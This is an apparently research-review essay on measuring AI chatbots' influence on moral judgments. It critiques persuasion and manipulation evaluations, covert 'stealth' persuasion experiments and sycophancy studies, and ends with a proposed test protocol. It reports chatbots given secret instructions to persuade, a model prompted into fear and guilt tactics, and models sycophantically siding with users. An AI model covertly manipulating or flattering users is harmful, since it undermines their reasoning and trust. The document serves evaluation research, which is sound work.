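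The shift was gone by the next task. After the third dilemma, which took about six minutes, the chatbot groups differed from the control group by between −0.06 and 0.08 points. About a third of the narrowing came from the control group's scores continuing to rise, and the rest came from the chatbot groups' scores falling back. Rahman and colleagues interpret the shift as a change in which values were active at that moment, not in the person's lasting priorities. That seems right, and it means that Lyu and colleagues' policy ratings, which participants gave straight after the dilemmas, could reflect a similar temporary state of mind.

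The conversation took nearly four minutes longer than the reading, so some of the immediate shift may be due to extra time spent on the dilemma. The effect faded, but it came from one conversation that didn't push participants in any direction, and other conversations might have lasting effects. Rahman and colleagues cite a 30-minute exercise, aimed at changing particular values, that still had detectable effects four weeks later.

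### Effects that seem to grow

One experiment appears to show the opposite of fading. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people at the University of Hong Kong rated eight minor wrongs, such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor performance, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After rating four of the cases, participants discussed each one for five minutes with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their rating. It argued for leniency if they had answered above 5 and for strictness if below 5. After rating the other four, they chatted about neutral subjects, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. They rated every case again straight away, and 47 of them did so once more about two weeks later.

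| Chatbot's aim | People | First rating | After the chat | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter judgment | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| More lenient judgment | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral chat | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Teng and colleagues describe the effect as strengthening over the two weeks, but the further movement after the chat was not statistically significant in either direction, so chance could easily account for it.

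A bigger problem is that the control condition doesn't rule out regression to the mean. The chatbot argued for a lower rating when the first was high and a higher one when it was low, so regression moved ratings in the same direction as the chatbot. The neutral cases include both high and low first ratings, so regression cancels out in their average, which can stay flat even if ratings in the other cases drifted.

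The same fault affects Teng and colleagues' index of persuasion. For the persuaded cases, it counts movement in the chatbot's direction as positive, whether up or down, and divides it by the first rating. For the neutral cases, it counts only rises as positive. If one rating drifts from 8 to 7 and another from 3 to 4 with no persuasion, the two changes average 0.23 when scored like the persuaded cases but 0.10 when scored like the neutral ones. Even on this index, which favours the persuaded cases, the gap between persuaded and neutral cases grew little, from 0.107 after the chat to 0.128 two weeks later.

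In their supplement, Teng and colleagues checked for regression to the mean by comparing persuaded cases with neutral ones that had started on the same side of 5. The immediate effect remained significant in both directions, though only just for leniency (p = 0.045), so the chats probably did move people. Over the next two weeks, neutral cases with high first ratings fell significantly, while ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that the persuasion lasted, but it also means that the effect toward leniency was shrinking relative to the neutral cases. Since they don't report how far the neutral ratings fell, it is hard to say how much of the effect was left.

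If a larger study found real growth, it could have several explanations. A wish to stay consistent may hold people back at first and fade once they forget their first rating. They may also have kept thinking about the manager and her relative, or discussed the case with friends. Teng and colleagues suggest that chatbots tailor their arguments unusually well, and they contrast their result with an earlier finding that conformity to other people's ratings disappears within about three days. But participants in conformity experiments typically see only other people's ratings, with no arguments to remember. Research on political persuasion has also found lasting effects of argument, so such effects aren't unique to chatbots or moral questions.

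Teng and colleagues report that the effects did not extend to judgments of how severely the wrongdoer deserved punishment, but their results are more mixed. Punishment ratings shifted slightly in the chatbot's direction straight after the chat, on the same kind of index, and the difference from the neutral cases was gone two weeks later. Among the 26 people who had cases of every kind, average punishment ratings always moved the same way as immorality ratings, by roughly half to two-thirds as much. When the chatbot had argued for strictness, average punishment ratings rose from 3.23 to 3.94 and then to 4.25, and only the last figure differed significantly from the first. The study is too small to distinguish an effect half as large as the one on immorality ratings from no effect.

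This matters for the claim in the paper's title that the chats changed values. Someone who has come to think worse of nepotism should usually want it punished more, and the data neither establish nor rule out that participants did. Participants also judged the same eight cases every time. As in Lyu and colleagues' first study, they kept a new verdict on something they had discussed and were not asked about anything else.

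The experiments with a two-week delay tested only familiar cases, and those that tested new cases did so within the same session. Together, they don't show that chatbots cause lasting changes that carry over to new cases. Only one of these studies tested for the same kind of carry-over twice, and the carry-over had disappeared by the second test.

### From judgment to conduct

The punishment ratings in Teng and colleagues' study had no real consequences, but Maier and colleagues promised to carry out the winner's decision about how to split the £97 lottery prize with the Against Malaria Foundation. They analysed 423 decisions.

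None of the differences between the groups was significant, but the data leave a good deal of room for real effects:

| Comparison | Difference in donation | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot against no advice | −£4.60 | −£10 to +£1 |
| Chatbot against human advisor | −£2.50 | −£8 to +£3 |
| Human advisor against no advice | −£2.10 | −£8 to +£4 |

A chatbot that cut donations by £10 would have cut them by a third. Under Maier and colleagues' assumptions, the data are only 2.4 times as likely if the chatbot had no effect as if it had one. The evidence that chatbot and human advisors had the same effect is stronger, with the data 5.2 times as likely if they did as if they did not. Only 64% of the people with a human advisor believed they were talking to a human, but excluding the others did not change the donation results.

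Participants rated the chatbot more highly than the human advisors and said it had changed their minds slightly more. Yet the amount they had named before getting advice accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in their final donations. This is good evidence against using people's opinion of an advisor, or their own report of having changed their minds, in place of observing what they do.

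Maier and colleagues' experiment is weaker evidence that moral influence does not extend to behaviour. They described the lottery to the chatbot and told it to keep to the subject, but did not ask it to argue for giving more or less. They also measured no moral judgment apart from the donation, so the experiment cannot show a shift in judgment that failed to change what people gave.

People's behaviour does change when researchers tell an AI to persuade them. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had British adults talk to AI models for about seven minutes, either about a real petition or about something neutral. Across two experiments with 14,779 people, the persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. In the first, people also gave £0.08 more of a small bonus to the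 organisation behind the petition. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI can be more persuasive than skilled people. The null result on donations in the lottery therefore probably has more to do with the chatbot's task than with any limit on its ability to persuade.

The petition experiments also measured people's attitudes, and shifts in attitude seem only loosely linked to signing. The models and strategies that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across fifteen combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. With so few points, both results are still compatible with a correlation of 0.5. But attitudes also changed mainly among people who had not supported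 the cause, whereas the extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters, which is another sign that the two effects are separate.

Conduct can therefore change without any change in values. Someone who has always thought that Dana should keep her promise may talk to a chatbot about her and then call a friend they had been putting off calling. An experimenter would detect this effect by counting phone calls but not by measuring weight of advice.

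## How do these methods compare with existing tests of AI persuasion?

The petition experiments belong to a line of research that developed separately from the work on advice. In a persuasion evaluation, researchers test how much an AI system's messages or conversations change people's attitudes, beliefs or actions. They usually worry that someone will use AI to swing an election or commit fraud, so they tell the system to persuade people and measure how well it does. The advisors in Yaniv's experiments were students guessing dates, and they weren't trying to persuade anyone.

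### Points moved

*Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (Anthropic, 2024) used a very simple score. Participants rated their support for a claim, such as that governments should regulate emotional AI companions, from 1 to 7. They then read an argument of about 250 words for the claim and rated their support again.

persuasiveness = final support − initial support

One existing test of AI persuasion measures how much readers' ratings change after they read an argument, but doesn't divide that change by the distance between the first rating and the advice, as weight of advice does. On this measure, arguments by Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, were about as persuasive as arguments by human participants. Most readers' ratings moved by one point or not at all.

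As a control, Anthropic showed people arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and found that they hardly changed their minds. This control is weak because people who are certain of an answer have little reason to change it when asked twice, while people who have never thought about AI companions may change theirs a good deal just from being asked again. The forum post *Can we predict persuasiveness better than Anthropic* points out that each argument had only three ratings, mostly from different people. The scores of single arguments are therefore noisy.

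Later evaluations mostly use a control group. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measured persuasion as the average opinion after a persuasive conversation minus the average opinion of people who had no such conversation. In three experiments, it found that extra training on successful persuasive conversations mattered more than a model's size. A small open-source model with this training matched or beat much larger ones. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven leading models in two survey experiments (19,145 responses or participants in all) and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

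Researchers can also randomly assign which side the AI takes. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) describes two studies of voters that used this design. Comparing the results for the two sides gives the directional contrast.

### AI against expert persuaders

In the most thorough of these evaluations, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI models with expert human persuaders. Participants in Britain rated a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

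The analysis amounts to fitting an equation like this:

final attitude = constant + b × first attitude + effect of the persuader + error.

The first attitude makes the estimate more precise, but it isn't part of a denominator, and the control group takes care of drift.

| Human persuaders | Number | Points moved, compared with control | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
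| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. For the coached round, 43 of them returned and studied what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but they still lost.

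The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and across thirteen groups the average number of claims predicted persuasion very well (R² = 0.89).

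That doesn't establish that people weighed the claims. The limit changed length, speed and content together, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people may take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. Someone who does this is closer to Leo, who deferred to the chatbot, than to Mia, who was convinced. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the other side had made things up.

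Turning the AI's 13 points into a weight raises the same problem as the laptop advice, because the AI recommended no number. For a participant who moves from 40 to 53, the weight is 0.22 if we treat the AI's case as recommending 100 and 0.43 if we treat it as recommending 70. Counting points avoids this choice, but point changes are hard to compare between people with different starting views. The AI's lead over humans was 8.7 points among people fairly opposed to the policy (the 25th percentile) and 3.7 among people fairly favourable to it (the 75th), and part of that difference may be because the second group had less room to move up the scale.

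Hackenburg and colleagues also report something close to a switch rate. Of the people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the different groups of humans. Some of that 48% would have switched anyway, but that can't explain the gap between AI and humans.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect among people who answered a follow-up survey had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4.

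### Eight weeks of covert argument

Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to take part in a political discussion. In ordinary use, an AI can discuss politics only when the subject comes up. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested how much difference that makes.

The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot and had American voters use it for four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group of 1,422 people used a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone regardless of need) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used the ordinary version. At the end, one of those two groups, made up of 632 people, had one openly persuasive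 conversation about basic income, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

| Measure of movement toward the AI's side | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in hypothetical votes on a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The last row has attracted the most attention, but Velez and colleagues chose its yes-or-no scoring after the experiment, and the 1-point figure could plausibly be anything from −2 to 4. The covert effect in standard deviations is barely distinguishable from zero.

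People moved about as far as in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, even though 21 points looks much larger than the 13 reported there. They moved 0.49 of a step on a five-point scale, which is four steps long, so they moved 12% of its length. The 21 points measure how many people crossed into or out of support, not how far they moved.

Covert persuasion failed largely because many people in the covert group never saw basic income mentioned. After five weeks, only a third had. Velez and colleagues then added an economic news story and suggested questions to everyone's home screen, but 40% of the group still never saw a mention. The secret instructions raised the share of people who got at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. On the usual assumptions, the effect on the people they reached was therefore about 0.034/0.51, or 0.07 standard deviations.

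That is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert arguments were shorter, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Timing matters too, because people rated basic income straight after the open conversation but often days or weeks after a covert remark. Velez and colleagues partly address this by looking at people who had an opening for a covert argument within a day of the final survey. For these people, being in the covert group had an effect of 0.10 standard deviations, though this comparison isn't fully randomised. The researchers cancelled a planned follow-up, so we don't know how much of the open conversation's effect would have lasted.

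A demand effect may also partly explain the open conversation's result, because people had answered the same questions just before and could easily tell that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. Even users of the covert version were slightly more likely than the control group to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it.

### Changed sides, signatures and money

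Some developers test specifically for manipulation. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, define it as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning. They tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, with questions about public policy, investments and food supplements. Participants rated their view from 0 to 100, either talked to the model or read cards with one-sided arguments, and then rated their view again.

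The scoring depends on where each person started. For someone whose first view opposed the AI's goal, the researchers recorded whether they changed sides. For everyone else, they recorded whether the view grew stronger. The first of these measures is a switch rate with the correct denominator, but Akbulut and colleagues report it as an odds ratio:

odds ratio = (people who switched / people who didn't, with the AI) / (the same ratio, with the cards).

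If 33 of 100 people switch after talking to the AI and 20 of 100 switch after reading the cards, the odds of switching are 0.49 and 0.25, and the ratio is about 2. A ratio of 1 means the AI did no better than the cards, which also argue for one side and may have moved many people themselves. The supplement cards were unusually effective, and one version of the AI strengthened people's views less often than those cards did.

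When the researchers told Gemini 3 Pro to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, 30.3% of its replies in the policy conversations used at least one, compared with 8.8% when they gave it only a hidden goal. But the two versions often had similar effects on participants. The data also don't distinguish people who changed sides because of good reasons from people who changed because they were scared, so a high score doesn't prove manipulation. Weight of advice has a similar limit, since a high value doesn't prove that someone deferred to the AI.

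Other tests measure actions. In Hackenburg and colleagues' final experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave 21p more than the control group, and those who had talked to professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity gave 7p more. Neither effect was detectable when people got a new bonus about four and a half months later. With donations, researchers don't have to convert between attitude scales or assign a point value to an argument's recommendation. But donations aren't a substitute for moral judgments, because attitudes and actions were only loosely linked in Hackenburg and colleagues' petition study.

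### Asking people which argument is better

A cheaper method is to have raters compare texts. In its system card for the o1 model, OpenAI (2024) compared AI replies with human ones from ChangeMyView, an online forum where people invite others to change their minds. OpenAI estimated a roughly 80–90% chance that an AI reply would be rated more persuasive than a randomly chosen human reply.

An argument can score well on such a test without changing anyone's mind, and readers who already agree with it may rate it most generously. A text can also seem persuasive without being well argued. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) covers 192 debates on British politics between 13 people and nine AI configurations. In 9,702 pairwise judgments, raters ranked all nine AI configurations above every human, but the AI configurations ranked much lower when formal debate rules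 decided the winner. Neither ranking measures how far a reader's judgment of Dana's case would move.

### Simulated users

Many evaluations now have one language model try to persuade another, which plays the user in place of a person. This is cheap and allows tests that would be unethical on humans. In OpenAI's MakeMePay, for instance, a model plays a con artist trying to get money out of another model.

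The existing score most like weight of advice comes from a test of this kind. In Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025), in *Persuade Me if You Can*, the simulated user reports its agreement with a claim from 1 to 5 before and after a conversation. If agreement rises,

normalised change = (final − initial) / (5 − initial),

and if it falls,

normalised change = (final − initial) / (initial − 1).

A simulated user that goes from 2 to 4 has covered two of the three available steps, a score of 0.67. This equals the weight of advice if the persuader recommends 5. However, the separate rule for falls can produce a nonzero average even when persuasion has no effect. Suppose two simulated users start at 2, and random variation moves one up to 3 and the other down to 1. Their scores are 0.33 and −1, which average −0.33. Weight of advice with a recommendation of 5 would give 0.33 and −0.33, which average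 zero.

Tests of this kind also differ in which models they rank as most persuasive. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine automated tests, most with simulated users, on the same fifteen models. Seven models came first on at least one test. Among the eight tests that gave reliable results, the average correlation between rankings was only 0.25.

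Refusals account for some of this. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every round of a game in which it had to trick another model into saying a secret word, so it scored zero. In a test of arguing for false claims, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim in 64% of its texts instead of defending it. When it did defend the claim, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% for all models. A low score can therefore mean that a model persuades badly or that it declines to try. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, separately measures how often models try. When asked to persuade on subjects such as torture, Gemini 3 Pro tried nearly every time, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 tried less than 10% of the time.

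It is unclear how well simulated users stand in for people. Anthropic found in 2024 that models' ratings of persuasiveness matched human ones poorly. Bozdag and colleagues' simulated conversations did rank three Claude models in the same order as Anthropic's human participants had. But when Bozdag and colleagues asked models which of two arguments people had found more persuasive, the models were right only 49–55% of the time, which is close to chance. *Ψ-Bench* (2026) proposes simulated users with individual personalities, which might help. For moral advice, a simulated user would also have to resist changing its first answer about as much as people do, and for similar reasons.

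### The tests side by side

| Test | What it measures | Does the starting view count? | Does the advice need a location? | Usual comparison | Was the AI told to persuade? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice | Share of the distance to the advice | Yes, for every person | Yes | Often none | Sometimes |
| Switch rate | Share of people who change sides | Yes, to identify who could switch | Only a side | Agreeing advice, or none at all | Sometimes |
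| Attitude change | Points moved toward one side | Optional, for precision | Only a side | Unrelated conversation | Yes |
| Akbulut and colleagues' test | Odds of changing sides or growing firmer | Yes | Only a side | One-sided cards | Given a goal, and sometimes told to manipulate |
| Rating of arguments | Which text seems more persuasive | Usually not | No | Human text | Yes |
| Obtaining an action | Signatures or money | Optional | No | Unrelated conversation | Yes |
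| Bozdag and colleagues' simulated users | Share of the room left on the scale | Yes | Assumed to be the end of the scale | Other models | Yes |

These differences can reverse a ranking. Suppose that two chatbots advise people on whether Dana should take the extra shift. Alder tells everyone that it is 90 points acceptable, and Birch tells everyone 50. Four people consult each chatbot, and the two groups start with the same answers:

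| First answer | Final answer, Alder | Weight, Alder | Final answer, Birch | Weight, Birch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26 | 0.20 | 22 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 34 | 0.20 | 32 | 0.40 |
| 30 | 45 | 0.25 | 40 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 55 | 0.30 | 46 | 0.60 |
| Average: 25 | 40 | 0.24 | 35 | 0.45 |

Alder moves people 15 points and Birch moves them 10, but Birch's weight of advice is nearly twice Alder's. Only Alder moves anyone across the midpoint, and it moves one person.

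To measure how much a chatbot's advice changes people's judgments, we should count points. Dana's friend, who may have to move house alone, has reason to care about that change. Weight of advice is better for measuring how much people count the chatbot's opinion against their own, and the switch rate is better for measuring how many people reverse their verdict. The weights don't prove that people respect Birch more, because they are also affected by the distance between the advice and people's initial judgments. A fair comparison would have both chatbots recommend the same number.

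Bozdag and colleagues' score resembles weight of advice, but it ranks Alder above Birch, as the change in points does. Adapted to this slider, the score divides each rise by the distance from the starting rating to 100, which gives 0.20 for Alder and 0.13 for Birch.

A control group matters more for Birch than for Alder. Suppose people with the same first answers get no advice and each end 4 points higher. Subtracting those 4 points leaves shifts of 11 points for Alder and 6 for Birch. The average weight falls from 0.24 to 0.17 for Alder and from 0.45 to 0.24 for Birch. Birch's falls more because its advice is closer to the first answers, so 4 points are a larger share of the distance. Without a control group, weight of advice can therefore overstate the influence of a chatbot that stays close to its users' views.

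### When the user asks for moral advice

The small effect that Velez and colleagues found is a poor guide to moral advice, because their covert chatbot needed an opening to come up during eight weeks of conversation, while someone who asks a chatbot about Dana has already provided one. The open conversation is a closer match, although its participants hadn't asked for help with basic income. People who seek moral advice are probably less sure than average, which should make them easier to influence. Many may also start near the middle of the slider, where a small shift changes their verdict. An experiment that assigns dilemmas to paid volunteers can miss both effects.

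An ordinary assistant may also have no aim to persuade. Persuasion evaluations mostly measure what a system can do for someone who wants to change minds, as do tests of chatbots built to promote one moral principle. This aim may matter a great deal. Hackenburg and colleagues told their AI to raise money, and it did. Maier and colleagues' chatbot had no such instruction and had no detectable effect on donations, though the two experiments also differed in other ways.

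The brief shifts in values in Rahman and colleagues' study suggest that an assistant isn't neutral just because it has no aim to persuade. An assistant with a slight, unintended lean toward keeping promises would push all its users in the same direction. This kind of influence is awkward to score because we can't tell whether a shift points toward the AI's side until we know which side the AI took. Researchers know this in advance when they assign the side, but with an ordinary assistant, someone has to read the conversations and judge what it recommended, if anything. It also matters how often ordinary assistants oppose their users.

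Finally, these moral questions have no agreed right answer. If an AI persuades people that Canada is part of the United Kingdom, one of the false claims in Bozdag and colleagues' test, any movement toward the claim makes their beliefs less accurate. If it talks them into the worse of two index funds, we can calculate how much money they lose. If a chatbot moves someone 15 points toward approving of the extra shift, an evaluator can check whether it invented the friend's two brothers and whether it used guilt or fear. But whether the change improved the person's judgment depends on how much a promise to a friend should count against a day's pay, and the people running the test may disagree about that.

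## What would a sound test of an AI system's moral influence look like?

In most experiments on moral advice from AI, including those by Lyu and colleagues and Teng and colleagues, the researchers chose what the AI would recommend. These experiments can't show what an ordinary assistant would tell someone who asked about Dana's extra shift, or whether it would take a side.

### What chatbots say when people ask

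In *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments*, Ayad and Mitra (2026) sent four models 690 simulated requests for a verdict on everyday conflicts. No model refused any request. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave an explicit verdict about 65% of the time, while the other three more often offered perspectives and suggestions without a verdict.

The verdicts a model gives depend heavily on how researchers ask for them. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. When four models had to choose a verdict from a list, they blamed only the writer in 38.2% of cases. When the same models received only the story and could reply as they liked, the figure fell to 9.2%, and about a fifth of replies contained no verdict. The free-reply shares are approximate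 because another model sorted the replies into categories, and human coders often disagreed about the finer ones. A multiple-choice test therefore overstates how often a chatbot will tell its users they are in the wrong.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on 2,000 posts from the same forum, all by writers the community had judged to be at fault. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) sent opening messages about thirty decisions, some of them moral, to 102 models released up to September 2026. Every model raised more considerations for the user's side than against it, with no significant trend since 2024.

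A user's stated opinion can also shift a model's verdict. Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, simulated 48,000 conversations about 200 dilemmas. Two Gemini models and GPT-5.4 Pro moved toward the user's stated view by 2 to 6.5% of the scale on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 did not move significantly. Swapping the order of the same two considerations also reversed the recommendation in 13 to 22% of cases, usually in favour of whichever came last.

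Zhou, Littlejohn and colleagues (2026), in *The Moral Cost of Agreement*, had GPT-5.4 models rate 25 scenarios from −5 to 5, with and without a rating from the user. When the user gave −5 and claimed that everyone agreed, the Mini model's ratings moved 2.6 points closer to the user's on average, compared with only 0.2 points when the user gave 5 and made the same claim. This need not conflict with the finding that chatbots excuse their users. The example scenario concerns a stranger, a financial analyst who used unapproved software, and a chatbot can please its user by condemning someone else. Users also don't always get the agreement they want. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva added a sentence such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here", the models they tested blamed the writer slightly more often.

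### When the chatbot agrees

Weight of advice needs a gap between a person's first rating and the advice, and sycophancy can remove it. Suppose Omar rates Dana's extra shift at 30. Without being told his view, a chatbot would recommend 60, but Omar mentions that he thinks she should keep her promise, and it recommends 32. He stays at 30, so his weight of advice is 0, but he has gone from 60% to 85% sure that she should keep her promise. Only a confidence rating would record that change.

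Omar has little reason to be more confident in his view if the chatbot would have agreed just as readily with the opposite one. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows how a person who updates rationally on confirming evidence can grow more certain of a false belief. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics, in which brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect.

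Cheng and colleagues found something similar for moral judgments about people's own lives. They had 800 people discuss a real past conflict with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. On scales from 1 to 7, users of the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right and were half a point less willing to repair the relationship. But the study had no group without a chatbot, so part of the gap may come from the non-sycophantic version talking people out of their view.

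Conlon and Schwardmann included a comparison group that had no conversation. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each, such as how much money to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either made their final choice immediately or first talked to a chatbot for up to four minutes. On average, 62% of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised favoured the user's leaning. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without the chat. Of 249 experts, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would drive them apart.

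A version instructed to be more sycophantic didn't bring people's choices closer together or detectably drive them apart. The moral decisions followed the same pattern as the others, although most of them concerned money and none resembled a broken promise to a friend. People who used the ordinary chatbot made more similar choices and also became more confident that they had made the best decision, so a test that measured only one of these effects would have missed the other.

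### Distance times weight

Rearranged, the formula for weight of advice gives the number of points a user moves:

movement = distance to the advice × weight of advice.

Suppose one assistant's advice is 5 points away from its user's initial judgment and gets a weight of 0.4, so the user moves 2 points. Another assistant's advice is 40 points away and gets a weight of only 0.1, but its user moves 4 points.

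A test should report distance, weight and their product, because distance and weight can change for different reasons. Making an assistant more agreeable reduces the distance between its advice and the user's initial judgment, whereas a warning label may reduce the weight the user gives that advice. Even if users gave two assistants the same weight of 0.4, one whose advice was 5 points from the user's initial judgment would move the user 2 points, and one whose advice was 40 points away would move the user 16.

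The calculation has to be done person by person. If half the users are like the first and half like the second, the average distance is 22.5 points and the average weight is 0.25. Multiplying these averages gives 5.6 points, but the users moved only 3 points on average. The product is too high here because the users who got the most distant advice gave it the least weight.

### A protocol

Researchers should start by choosing dilemmas without knowing how the system will answer them. Conlon and Schwardmann took their decisions from an earlier study so that they couldn't favour cases likely to give a particular result. For moral advice, a researcher could draw 40 everyday dilemmas at random from a large collection, then have people outside the experiment judge them without advice. The researcher should then drop any dilemma on which many people answer 0 or 100, since the Leiden experiment lost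 nearly a third of its scores on one such case. Each remaining dilemma also needs two partner cases that present the same conflict in a different story. One partner for Dana's case could be the choice between overtime and the friend in hospital.

The researcher then finds out what the system recommends when it doesn't know the user's view. The researcher puts each dilemma to it perhaps 30 times, always in a fresh conversation, and varies the wording and the order of the considerations. The system should be free to answer as it likes. Independent raters place each reply on the slider or mark it as having no verdict, and the average position is the system's usual advice. Tennant and colleagues used a scale with nine anchor points from "definitely do not do it" to "definitely do it". A language model using this scale matched human ratings exactly 86% of the time, so most of the rating could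 be automated. If the system usually takes no side on a dilemma, it has no usual advice there, and the number of such dilemmas is worth reporting.

Participants now read four of the dilemmas. A random half give a first judgment and a confidence rating for each, and the other half don't, which shows whether asking early changes the result. The researcher randomly assigns each person to one of three groups: one discusses the dilemmas with the system, one talks to it about something unrelated, and one has no conversation but waits equally long. (A developer who wants to know whether to make the system less agreeable could add other versions of it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compares a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot in this way.)

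The system should have the same settings as the public product, and participants should write their own messages. Conlon and Schwardmann supplied an editable opening message that stated the participant's leaning, so most chatbots knew the user's view. In ordinary use, some people never reveal their views, and the test should also capture whether they do. Real conversations can also last much longer than four minutes. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes people who asked an AI to rule on their spending, dating and careers over 10 to more than 200 exchanges, and who often adopted its verdicts as their own standards. An experiment with one short conversation per dilemma probably underestimates this kind of influence.

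After the conversation, participants give a final judgment and a confidence rating, then judge one of the partner cases. The researcher waits until after these judgments to ask what position they thought the system took. Four weeks later, participants judge the original dilemmas again, along with the partner cases they haven't seen, to test whether any change has lasted and extends to those cases. Raters read the conversations and record what the system recommended. The researcher then compares these recommendations with the system's usual advice to measure how far they shifted toward each user's view.

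### What to fix in advance

The main score should be the number of points people move toward the system's usual advice because they talked to it. For each participant with a first judgment, let direction be 1 if the usual advice is higher than that judgment and −1 if it is lower. Let chat be 1 for people who discussed the dilemma with the system and 0 for people who had no conversation. The researcher then fits

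final judgment = dilemma average + b × first judgment + d × direction + m × direction × chat + error,

with allowances for differences between people and between dilemmas. The main score is m. The control group has a direction too, although it never hears the advice, so d absorbs any drift that happens to point the same way.

If m is 3 and the usual advice is 25 points away on average, people have moved an extra 12% of the way toward it. If m is negative, the conversations have left users further from the view the system gives when it doesn't know theirs, which strong sycophancy could cause. People whose first judgment equals the usual advice can't move toward it, so the main score excludes them in every group, but their confidence ratings still count.

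The main score should use the system's usual advice, because what the system recommends in a conversation depends on what the user tells it. Stubborn users, for example, may get milder advice than open-minded ones. A score based on the advice each person received would mix the system's influence on users with their influence on it. Researchers should report that score too, but as a secondary result.

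Exclusions should depend only on what happens before random assignment. Conlon and Schwardmann used attention and comprehension questions to screen out 13.6% of people before they started any task. Afterwards they removed only one more person, who wrote nothing beyond the opening message. A moral test should keep that person, along with anyone whose chatbot gave no verdict and anyone who misremembers what it said, because all of these things happen when people use the system.

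### How many people

A sample-size calculation depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. Suppose that is 3 points on the 100-point slider, a little less than the uncontrolled shift in the Leiden experiment. A standard deviation of 30 points is a reasonable guess, because Teng and colleagues' pilot ratings had standard deviations of about 2 to 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 9, or 25 to 35 points on the slider. Suppose also that first judgments explain 45% of the variance in final ones, the figure that *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment on political persuasion, uses in its own calculation.

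For a 90% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, with one dilemma per person,

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² × 30² × (1 − 0.45) / 3²,

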